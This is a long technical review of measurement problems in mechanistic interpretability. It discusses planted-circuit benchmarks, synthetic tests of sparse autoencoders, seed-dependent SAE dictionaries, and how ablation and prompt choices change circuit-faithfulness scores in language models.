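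Four neurons were enough in one model of 1.7 billion parameters, while two models of about a billion parameters needed seven and eight. Across all questions and models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer on its own. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz calls this pattern exploratory because he chose the cutoff between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the results. Part of the pattern may come from the test, since a weak preference is easier to overturn. Still, non-uniqueness occurs outside toy networks, though not in every case.

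In the experiments that varied network size and tasks, Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network's components, because there were too many larger circuits to check. Their counts are therefore lower bounds. A critic could object that a circuit containing two-thirds of a network explains little, and that a much stricter size limit would eliminate most of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues answer that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and ask why a very different explanation should be rejected because it has one more node.

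"Minimal" can also have several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small Boolean network in which different definitions select different circuits. The circuit with the fewest components is {v₁}. The pair {v₂, v₄} is also minimal in the sense that no smaller part of it suffices. A weaker definition, which requires only that removing any single component breaks the circuit, admits {v₁, v₂, v₃} even though v₁ alone would be enough. A fourth, still weaker definition admits a circuit of five components.

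Tests with more interventions would probably remove more candidates than a preference for small circuits would. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component, but they didn't repeat the counts under these rules. In the second XOR network, the rules should eliminate gates that differ only on forced combinations. In the OR network, the rules would leave only {h₁, h₂}, so researchers who want the smallest working part would have to accept a different target.

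### Planting a circuit

Another approach is to build a network around a known algorithm and check whether a tool finds it. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations can be carried out by attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. For example, one program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A multilayer perceptron marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. For the text "x a x x", the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The compiler assigns each step to a component, so the circuit is known.

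Compiled transformers differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero and that its features are not in superposition. A tool that works on such a network may do so because of these properties.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to implement the compiled circuits. Training had three goals. First, the network had to give the right output. Second, it had to respond correctly when the researchers swapped in activations from another text. For example, if the marks for "x a x x" are replaced with those for "a a x a", the outputs should become 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.25. Third, the output had to stay the same when they swapped the activations of a component outside the circuit. Without the third goal, components outside the circuit often had large effects, so the network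 had learned routes that nobody had planted.

The resulting benchmark has 86 transformers, and the published evaluation used 16 main ones. A circuit-discovery method does well if it keeps the components of the planted circuit and rejects the others. ACDC, which removes connections that hardly affect the output, clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep. An earlier comparison of the two on circuits found by hand had been inconclusive. A faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients performed poorly in its basic form, but a refined version came close to ACDC.

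The planted circuit is correct only for certain interventions. Gupta and colleagues point out that components outside it can still add a constant to the output. Replacing their activations with those from another text of the same task has no effect, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) may have a large effect. A tool that uses zero ablation could correctly measure this effect and report the component, but the benchmark would count that as an error.

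### Planting features

Developers of SAEs also use synthetic data, usually without a network. They choose a list of feature directions, switch a few features on at random strengths, and add up their directions to make an artificial activation. They train an SAE on many such activations without giving it the list, and can then score its dictionary against the list.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.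 TopK uses exactly 20 active entries for every activation, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

TopK recovered the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other three dictionaries are not equally good alternatives to the planted features, because they leave a third of the variance unexplained, while the planted features reproduce the activations exactly with about 20 entries at a time. The target was therefore well defined in this case, and those three dictionaries failed to recover it.

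In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE types then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones. Reconstruction quality therefore did not show which SAE had recovered more of the planted features. The bias towards common features fits the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues.

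A larger benchmark adds relations between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most belong to family trees of parents and children, like music and jazz, in which siblings exclude each other. The benchmark's main scores cover three things:

- how much of the variance the SAE explains
- how closely its directions match the planted ones, as an average cosine similarity
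- how well each entry's activity predicts that of its matching feature, as an F1 score, which combines missed and false activations and is 1 for a perfect match

Matryoshka SAEs found features best, with an F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to do better. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their active entries one after another, reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on finding features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but the features they learned got worse, because they had learned to exploit the overlap between directions.

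The SAEs in this benchmark have only 4,096 entries, because real SAEs are probably also smaller than the number of features in a language model. Knowing the planted features doesn't determine what such a small dictionary should contain. It could contain the most common planted features, or mixtures that cover more features and reduce the squared error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want clean features and treat mixtures as failures, which is reasonable but is a choice about what a small dictionary is for.

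Researchers can also use planted features to test the indirect scores they use for real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data, added a perfect dictionary made from the planted directions, and compared several of these scores with the known quality of each dictionary. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few entries can identify a concept, mostly tracked how well a dictionary matched the planted directions, with rank correlations as high as 0.87. Targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting a concept's entries damages that concept more than related ones, had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting.

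Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers delete the dictionary entries for gender. It did worse in one respect, because 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary at the standard setting. No study of a real model could have exposed this fault so directly, since nobody has a perfect dictionary for one.

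### Reference materials and commutability

Laboratories check their procedures in a similar way, using reference materials. A reference material is a sample that is stable and uniform enough for its purpose and has a known value of the property being measured. Sometimes the value is known because a chemist added a weighed amount of a substance. The chemist then has to make sure that the original sample contained none of it, much as Gupta and colleagues had to prevent their networks from using unplanted routes. A network meets the requirements of stability and uniformity because every copy has the same weights.

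Calibrating against a reference material with a known value can introduce errors if the material behaves differently from real samples. Suppose two procedures for measuring cholesterol both correctly give 5.0 for a patient's fresh blood serum. On a freeze-dried reference serum with a true value of 5.0, one gives 5.0 and the other gives 4.5, because freeze-drying has changed something that affects only the second procedure. If the laboratory rescales the second procedure to read 5.0 on the reference serum, it will wrongly give 5.6 for the patient. Metrologists call a reference material commutable if the results of two procedures have the same relationship on it as on real samples.

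Compiled transformers would probably fail this test, since a method can exploit their many zero weights. To check how realistic their planted networks were, Gupta and colleagues compared a compiled transformer, one with a planted circuit and one trained in the ordinary way on each of 11 tasks. They ran ACDC at various thresholds, ablated the nodes it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. The results for the ordinary transformers were closer to those for the planted ones than to those for the compiled ones. This is encouraging, but it compares three kinds of network under one method. A commutability test would check whether two methods, such as ACDC and a gradient-based one, differ on planted networks in the same way as on ordinary ones. This doesn't require knowing the true circuit of an ordinary network.

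Chanin and Garriga-Alonso come closer to such a test. They report that several comparisons between types of SAE give the same result on synthetic data as on language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on feature scores and badly on reconstruction in both settings. But the feature scores for language models are indirect, and Chanin later found them partly unreliable, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also concede that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns".

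The choice of synthetic data can change how good a score appears. When Chanin varied the planted model, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal score and the true match of directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Someone who tested only the most favourable variant would have concluded that the score was excellent. Some of the variation may be chance, since he tested each variant with only one random seed.

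### Whether the planted answer is the only correct one

A planted algorithm describes how somebody made the network, but other descriptions of the finished network may be equally correct. If two programs compile to the same weights, no test of the network can show which one the programmer wrote. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that many more algorithms could count as correct descriptions if researchers allow arbitrarily flexible maps between activations and variables.

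The planted answer also has a fixed level of detail. One of the benchmark transformers by Gupta and colleagues implements a simplified circuit for identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. The network has six layers with four attention heads each, and each step of the planted circuit corresponds to a whole layer. If a tool reports that only two heads in a layer perform its step, it may be right, but the planted circuit can't confirm it because training didn't specify which heads within the layer should perform the step.

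The two descriptions of music and jazz show how a second dictionary of features can be correct, and the family trees in the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allow the same ambiguity. An SAE might learn (−0.5, 1) for jazz when the planted direction is (0, 1). A training objective that limits only the number of active entries does not favor the planted direction.

The cosine similarity for jazz would then be 0.89 instead of 1, although the SAE has made no error that anyone could detect from the activations. The F1 score for jazz would still be 1, because the entry is active on exactly the right texts. In such a family, a low F1 score is therefore better evidence of a mistake than a moderately low cosine similarity, unless the benchmark's users have a separate reason to care about the planted direction.

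## Comparing sparse autoencoders across sizes, data and random seeds

Nobody built known features into GPT-2, so researchers have no correct list to check its SAE dictionaries against. They can compare the dictionaries with each other, as Regnault did with thermometers. If a model has features whether or not anyone looks for them, changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed, ought to leave most of the dictionary unchanged.

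Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, requires this of any instrument that learns from data how to turn observations into values. She calls a measurement stable if all admissible versions of the training process give about the same value for the same observation. A version is admissible if it follows the stated training protocol and is meant to measure the same quantity. Retraining with a new seed is admissible, but changing the measured quantity from air temperature to surface temperature isn't.

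In Žliobaitė's example, two linear models estimate temperature from partly different sets of sensors. Their errors are similar in size, and added noise affects both models similarly, but the gap between their estimates varies systematically with the true temperature. She concludes that the models don't provide a well-defined measurement, and that their disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. The dataset records the temperature, though, so at least one estimate must be wrong wherever the two differ. She grants that the temperature itself is well defined. In her account, instability can arise because no procedure could determine the target even from infinite data, or because the learning process leaves undetermined something that the data could determine. Her test doesn't distinguish between these causes.

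SAEs may disagree because they are poor instruments for measuring features the model does have, or because "the features of this model" is not a well-defined target. How their dictionaries disagree can help distinguish these explanations.

### Retraining with a different seed

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with different seeds on the output of one multilayer perceptron in Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 dictionary entries and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of the entries is arbitrary, they paired entries across the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once with the decoder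 directions and once with the encoder weights, which help determine when an entry is active. An entry counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared 42 per cent of their dictionary entries. When they compared nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries had no match in any other run. SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

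Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 hardly ever arises by chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The threshold also allows for much of the ambiguity between parent and child features. For example, the two possible directions for jazz have a similarity of 0.89, so they would count as a match. One drawback is that two entries can match a third without matching each other. If three runs place an entry at 0, 40 and 80 degrees in some plane, the middle one matches both of the others, which are too far apart to match.

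Many of the unmatched entries are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the entry was active. Yet its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. An entry that is easy to interpret therefore won't necessarily be produced by another run.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses. They attribute the disagreement between runs to local optima, solutions that no small change to the SAE would improve. But this explanation is also consistent with the SAE being a poor instrument, since a single dictionary might minimise the training objective without any of the runs finding it. The share of matching entries doesn't show whether the different solutions are equally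 good.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to measure the stability of individual entries. Each SAE had 16,384 entries, 64 of them active at a time, and only the initial weights differed. For every entry in one run, the team counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of the entries reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, which the team calls stable, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent, which it calls unstable.

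Deleting unstable entries harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable entries to make up for their lower frequency. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, such as a fragment of a word, for 39 per cent of unstable entries and 11 per cent of stable ones. Dictionaries trained from different seeds therefore differ most in the rare and superficial patterns they capture. That is reassuring for someone reconstructing typical activations, but less so for an auditor looking for a rare behaviour.

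Some of the instability clearly comes from the design of the SAE. A TopK SAE with 80 active entries explained 90.2 per cent of the variance, and 11.8 per cent of its dictionary was unstable. A JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate activation threshold for each entry, explained the same share of the variance with about 93 active entries, and 3.8 per cent of its dictionary was unstable, about two-thirds less.

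### Unstable directions in a stable subspace

Two runs may also learn different directions within the same subspace. For example, the idealised weekdays lie on a circle in a plane. One SAE might represent the circle with entries that point at Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and another with entries that point halfway between days. Few entries would match closely, but both sets would span the same plane.

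Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation by planting 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but an entry for one of the other 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. This result fits the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which does not cover dictionaries with three or more directions in one plane.

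The 20 features are still meaningful, since the experimenters know which ones they planted. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of them by grouping the artificial activations in which exactly one unstable entry was active. A different analysis of the same data could therefore find features that the SAE's dictionary had missed, so seed dependence in one tool doesn't prove that the data are insufficient to determine the features.

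In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one run also spanned much the same subspace as those from another. The subspace's effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly the directions spread over them, was 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Some overlap is therefore guaranteed, since any two 450-dimensional subspaces of that space must share at least 132 dimensions. The leading directions of one run's subspace also described other runs' unstable entries accurately, which is more informative than the overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues concede that this doesn't show that every unstable entry in a real model has the same origin.

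Hu and colleagues take the result as a reason to reconsider what to study. If individual entries change with the seed but the subspace they span doesn't, the subspace may be the better-defined target. It is also less informative, because we learn little about what an activation represents from knowing that it lies in a 450-dimensional space.

### Completeness, atomicity and dictionary size

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the canonical set of features that many researchers had hoped an SAE would find. Such a set is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its features don't break down into smaller parts). Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

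They tested completeness with a method called SAE stitching. They took an entry from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 entries, added it to one with 768, and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error fell, the entry had supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE was counting it twice. Of the 1,536 entries, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every entry in the smaller SAE, and adding entries like these tended to reduce the error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

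Atomicity is harder to reconcile with the results than completeness, because a small dictionary can be incomplete even if a model has features of its own. To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It had to rebuild each direction from about four of 2,304 new ones. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the original entry out of five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

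The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so part of Einstein's direction may be specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE also favours short descriptions, as the original SAE did, so its parts could themselves be combinations of simpler parts.

Leask and colleagues attribute compositions like Einstein to the sparsity penalty. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A small SAE with these six directions describes a blue square with two active entries of strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A larger SAE can have a separate entry for each of the nine combinations. It can describe the blue square equally well with a single entry of strength √2, pointing halfway between "blue" and "square", which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The larger SAE therefore has a lower loss, even though the network in this example has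 only six features.

Leask and colleagues conclude from these tests that no single SAE size gives a complete list of atomic features, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

Peng and colleagues expect a large enough SAE to recover both common and rare atoms if it has enough active entries. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, on the outputs of two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, using 90 million texts. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6 per cent of directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Matching entries by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7 and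 66.4 per cent.

These percentages are much higher than those for different seeds, but they are shares of a small dictionary. For Gemini, 72.6 per cent of 4,096 is about 2,970 directions, only 2.3 per cent of the largest dictionary. Both sets of results are compatible with a stable core of common features and a growing collection of rarer ones on which runs differ. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose found that seeds shared a smaller percentage of features in larger dictionaries, although the number shared can still be larger. In their experiments, 42 per cent of 32,768 entries is about 13,800, and 30 per cent of 131,000 is about 39,000, though these come from different models.

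Peng and colleagues also examined broad features that seem to vanish as an SAE grows. In the Gemini dictionaries, they looked for an entry that is active whenever a word begins with "a", and measured the share of words with particular first letters that it caught:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
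| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 entries, the broad feature has mostly disappeared, because "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own entries, which also contain the direction for "a". In the largest dictionary, the broad entry is back, alongside separate entries for the narrower groups. A researcher who stopped at 2,048 entries would miss this and might infer that larger SAEs just divide the same material more finely, with no natural place to stop.

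The number of active entries also changes between the rows, from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active entries too, the broad feature no longer disappeared and returned across sizes. The parent was therefore missing mainly because too few entries could be active at a time, which counts as a fault in the instrument. Directions still persisted across sizes when the team used 128 active entries throughout, so that result doesn't depend on the change in this setting.

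However, Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active entries reduced the overlap between seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the unstable share rose from 5 to 12 per cent as the number of active entries increased from 32 to 80. Both groups studied activations inside language models, and the best setting may differ for embedding models. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested their predictions on a language model's internal layers.

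### Changing the training text

If dictionaries recover the most common atoms first, SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that occur often in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on their full collection, on datasets built from Wikipedia, on datasets not built from it, and on two random groups of datasets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions in one dictionary had a match in another.

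For comparison, they ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the same texts. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. At most 15 per cent of the components matched between texts, and the median was 1 per cent, so the similarity of the texts alone doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs. PCA is a fairly weak baseline, though, because each component has to be perpendicular to all those before it, so one change early in the list can alter many later components.

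The missing matches count against the SAEs if "the features" means everything the model can represent, but not if it means the most concise description of activations on a stated text. Only in the first case is a new training text an admissible change in Žliobaitė's sense.

### Agreement that comes from the method or the text

Two SAEs can agree because they make the same mistake. PCA has no random seed, so it gives the same directions every time it is run on the same text, but few people would infer that the network is built out of principal components. In the example of colours and shapes, every seed might lead to the same nine combinations, because the penalty rewards them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with the older penalty on the total size of the entries had an unstable share below 1 per cent. These SAEs explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs, and their stability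 doesn't show that their entries are atomic.

SAEs can also agree because they were trained from the same random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers using these SAEs, and the shared seed probably explains part of their success.

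Shared text also makes SAEs agree, and it can produce interpretable features even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model described each sampled entry, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the entry. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control in which every occurrence of a token received fresh random numbers scored close to chance.

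The control suggests that the readable entries come from information about the input words, which even a random network passes on as long as each word has the same starting numbers each time. An SAE can detect this information, and its entry for a single word correctly describes the random network. Heap and colleagues found that entries for random networks tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens at every depth, while those for trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. Their result means that a readable entry may describe the text passing through the network rather than anything the network has learned, though they don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features.

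If agreement between seeds came only from the text and the SAE's training method, it should persist when the network's weights are replaced with random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the stable share of entries collapsed over a wide range of similarity thresholds, leaving mostly unstable ones, although automatic descriptions still scored well. Training GPT-2 had therefore given its activations a structure that different SAEs could find repeatedly. This is better evidence than agreement alone for features that exist independently of the method, because a shared bias that works equally on any activations can't explain the difference between trained and random weights. It doesn't rule out a bias that acts on learned structure, such as the preference for "blue square" over its two parts.

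### A poor instrument or an undefined target

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to rank dictionaries by something other than how well they agree. Suppose two runs disagree about a group of entries. If one dictionary reconstructs the activations better with the same number of active entries, the other has fallen short of a defined target. If they tie, the response of later layers to each competing direction may still favour one dictionary, as in the proposed test of the two directions for jazz. If they tie on every such test, there is no further fact for a better SAE to uncover, and researchers have to choose between the descriptions or accept both.

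Longer training can't replace this comparison. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent. The share would level off whether several dictionaries were equally good or each run was stuck in its own local optimum.

In another experiment, they pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 that recurred most often to start a new SAE, which they then trained briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable entries. Starting from the directions that recurred least often gave a much worse result. The recurring directions are therefore not an arbitrary selection, which supports the view that the core of the dictionary has a defined target.

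The training objective only loosely determines the remaining entries. An ordinary SAE, in which about 10 per cent of entries are unstable, reconstructs the activations about as well as a pooled one, which has very few unstable entries. Further training of the pooled dictionary also moved some of its stable entries towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction. Interventions on the network would be needed to show whether its computation also leaves these entries loosely determined.

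Compositions such as Einstein allow a sharper test, because the two explanations predict different results as SAEs grow. If the network represents Einstein through separate features for science, Germany and fame, a large enough SAE with enough active entries should give those features their own entries and stop repeating them inside the entries for individual people. Peng and colleagues saw something similar with first letters. The median similarity between the directions for different two-letter beginnings with "a" fell from 0.144 in the 32,768-entry dictionary to 0.008 in the largest, as expected if the shared "a" had moved into its own entry. If new compositions kept appearing at every size, even with well-chosen sparsity, it would be much harder to defend the hope for a final list of atoms. Results from the largest dictionary alone can't settle this, because Peng and colleagues use its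 entries as stand-ins for the true atoms and nobody has checked whether a still larger dictionary would split them again.

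## Measuring circuits in language models

Compared with a model's features, the effect of removing part of the model looks easy to measure, since a researcher can run the model with and without that part. Barez and colleagues propose a necessity score of this kind for a set of components S and a behaviour B:

necessity = 1 − (average performance on B with S replaced) / (average normal performance on B)

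A score of 0 means that replacing S does not reduce the model's performance, and a score of 1 means that replacing S reduces it to zero. The companion sufficiency score is the model's performance when the researcher keeps S and replaces everything else, divided by its normal performance.

The formula does not specify which reference value replaces the activations of S, which prompts represent the behaviour, or how to measure performance. Barez and colleagues accept that their metrics are "not uniquely correct". The necessity score is therefore a family of quantities that can differ a great deal.

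### One head, nine scores

Suppose a model has to complete "Anna and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to", and its score for "Anna" is 5 points higher than its score for "Ben". (These numbers are invented.) One attention head adds 3 of these points to "Anna" because Ben is the giver, and when Anna is the giver, it adds 3 points to "Ben" instead. Another head adds the other 2 points to "Anna" whatever the text is.

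The table gives the necessity of the head that tracks the giver. The average comes from a set of sentences in which "Anna" is the right answer two-thirds of the time, and the probabilities are calculated as if the two names were the model's only possible outputs.

| Replacement for the head's activation | Anna's lead afterwards | Necessity by lead | Necessity by probability of "Anna" | Necessity by accuracy |
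|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Average over the set | 3 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Value from a sentence where Anna is the giver | −1 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 1 |

All nine scores are correct. One exceeds 1 because the replacement makes the head favour Ben. The scores also depend on the prompts. If other components raise Anna's lead to 10 points on some sentences, zeroing the same head on those sentences gives a necessity, measured by lead, of 0.3 instead of 0.6.

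These choices also affect which heads seem to belong to the circuit. The head that always favours Anna contributes the same 2 points on every text, so its necessity, measured by lead, is 0.4 under zero ablation but 0 under the other two replacements.

### The choices behind a faithfulness test

Researchers noticed this problem in tests of whole circuits some time ago. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

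- the level of detail, such as attention heads, neurons or SAE features
- whether to replace a component's whole output, a single connection or a complete path from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether to replace activations at every token or only at some
- whether to put altered activations into a normal run or normal activations into an altered run
- whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it

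The examples given for each choice could form 384 combinations, though not all would make sense. In the seven earlier studies compared, no two research teams used the same combination. The performance metric is another choice.

Some seemingly technical choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing a head's whole output affects every later component that reads it, while replacing one connection affects only one of them. The best-known circuit in GPT-2, for sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, consists of specific connections, but its discoverers tested it by replacing whole outputs.

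The replacement value matters for a similar reason. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes. Replacing its activation with an average, or with its value on a similar prompt, removes only the information that varies between the prompts and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. A circuit that doesn't supply this shared information may therefore pass the test with averages but fail with zeros. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines the circuit's task. They don't prescribe one correct method. Faithfulness scores for the same circuit can thus differ because they measure different quantities.

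### Circuits that change with the prompts

Researchers who agree on every choice can still get different circuits from different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the target for each connection e as a population average:

μₑ = E[s(e, x, x′)]

Here, s is the change in performance on prompt x when the connection carries its value from an altered prompt x′. The average is over all prompt pairs that represent the task.

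Méloux and colleagues calculated s exactly for every connection in GPT-2 small. Its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean, and they infer that a connection's effect is a random variable, not a fixed property. The average can still be well defined, just as a bore of uneven width has a mean width. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean.

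Exact calculation is too slow for most work, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients with edge attribution patching (EAP) or a refined version, EAP-IG. With EAP, the standard deviation of the estimated effects often exceeded the mean. A circuit-discovery method then uses the averages to decide whether to include each connection, so small errors can change the circuit. If the cutoff is 0.100 and two connections have true effects of 0.101 and 0.099, an error of 5 per cent can put the wrong one in the circuit.

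Méloux and colleagues measured the result with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections with 14 in common have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The team ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and varied the prompts in three ways:

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
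|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

The rows aren't fully comparable because one of the three tasks had no paraphrases. More importantly, a circuit that gives a different answer from the model on 44 per cent of prompts isn't a good explanation, so the variety among such circuits is little evidence of how many good ones exist.

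One comparison avoids part of this problem. On a task in which Llama had to complete a date range with a later year, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits that each disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of prompts. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, but they shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.086. One version summed each connection's effects over the prompts and replaced activations with averages, while the other took the median effect and replaced them with activations from altered prompts.

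This difference is not a measurement error, because the sum and the median of a connection's effects are different quantities, as are its effects under different replacements. The same applies when Méloux and colleagues add random noise to the prompts' word embeddings. The circuit changes with the amount of noise, and they note that changing the amount also changes the question being asked.

Resampling, by contrast, doesn't change the target, so more prompts should reduce the disagreement. A better estimator can help too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests a revised gradient method, CEAP, on four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits are at least as stable under resampling as those from the older EAP-IG method and about equally faithful, so some of the instability came from EAP-IG. The paper also reports that different sentence templates for the same task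 activate distinct circuits. An average over all the templates is still well defined, but it may describe a circuit that the model doesn't use for any of them.

Méloux and colleagues accept that instability alone doesn't show that several circuits are equally correct. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

### Guaranteed stability

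Another way to get stable circuits is to leave out the unstable parts. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of a dataset. In their image experiments, each subset omits each example with probability 0.6. The circuit includes a component if the method selects it in more than 95 per cent of runs, and excludes it if the method rejects it that often. Otherwise the procedure makes no decision, and the circuit also omits the component.

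The guarantee comes from omitting images from each subset. If someone replaces one image in the dataset, 60 per cent of the subsets would have omitted it, so at most 40 per cent of the votes can change. A component with more than 95 per cent of the votes therefore keeps more than 55 per cent, still a majority. After two replacements, only 36 per cent of the subsets are certain to be unaffected, so a majority is no longer guaranteed. The image circuits are thus guaranteed against one edit, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Anani and colleagues extend the guarantee to as many as 59 edits on larger datasets, but by their formula each run must then omit almost 99 per cent of the examples.

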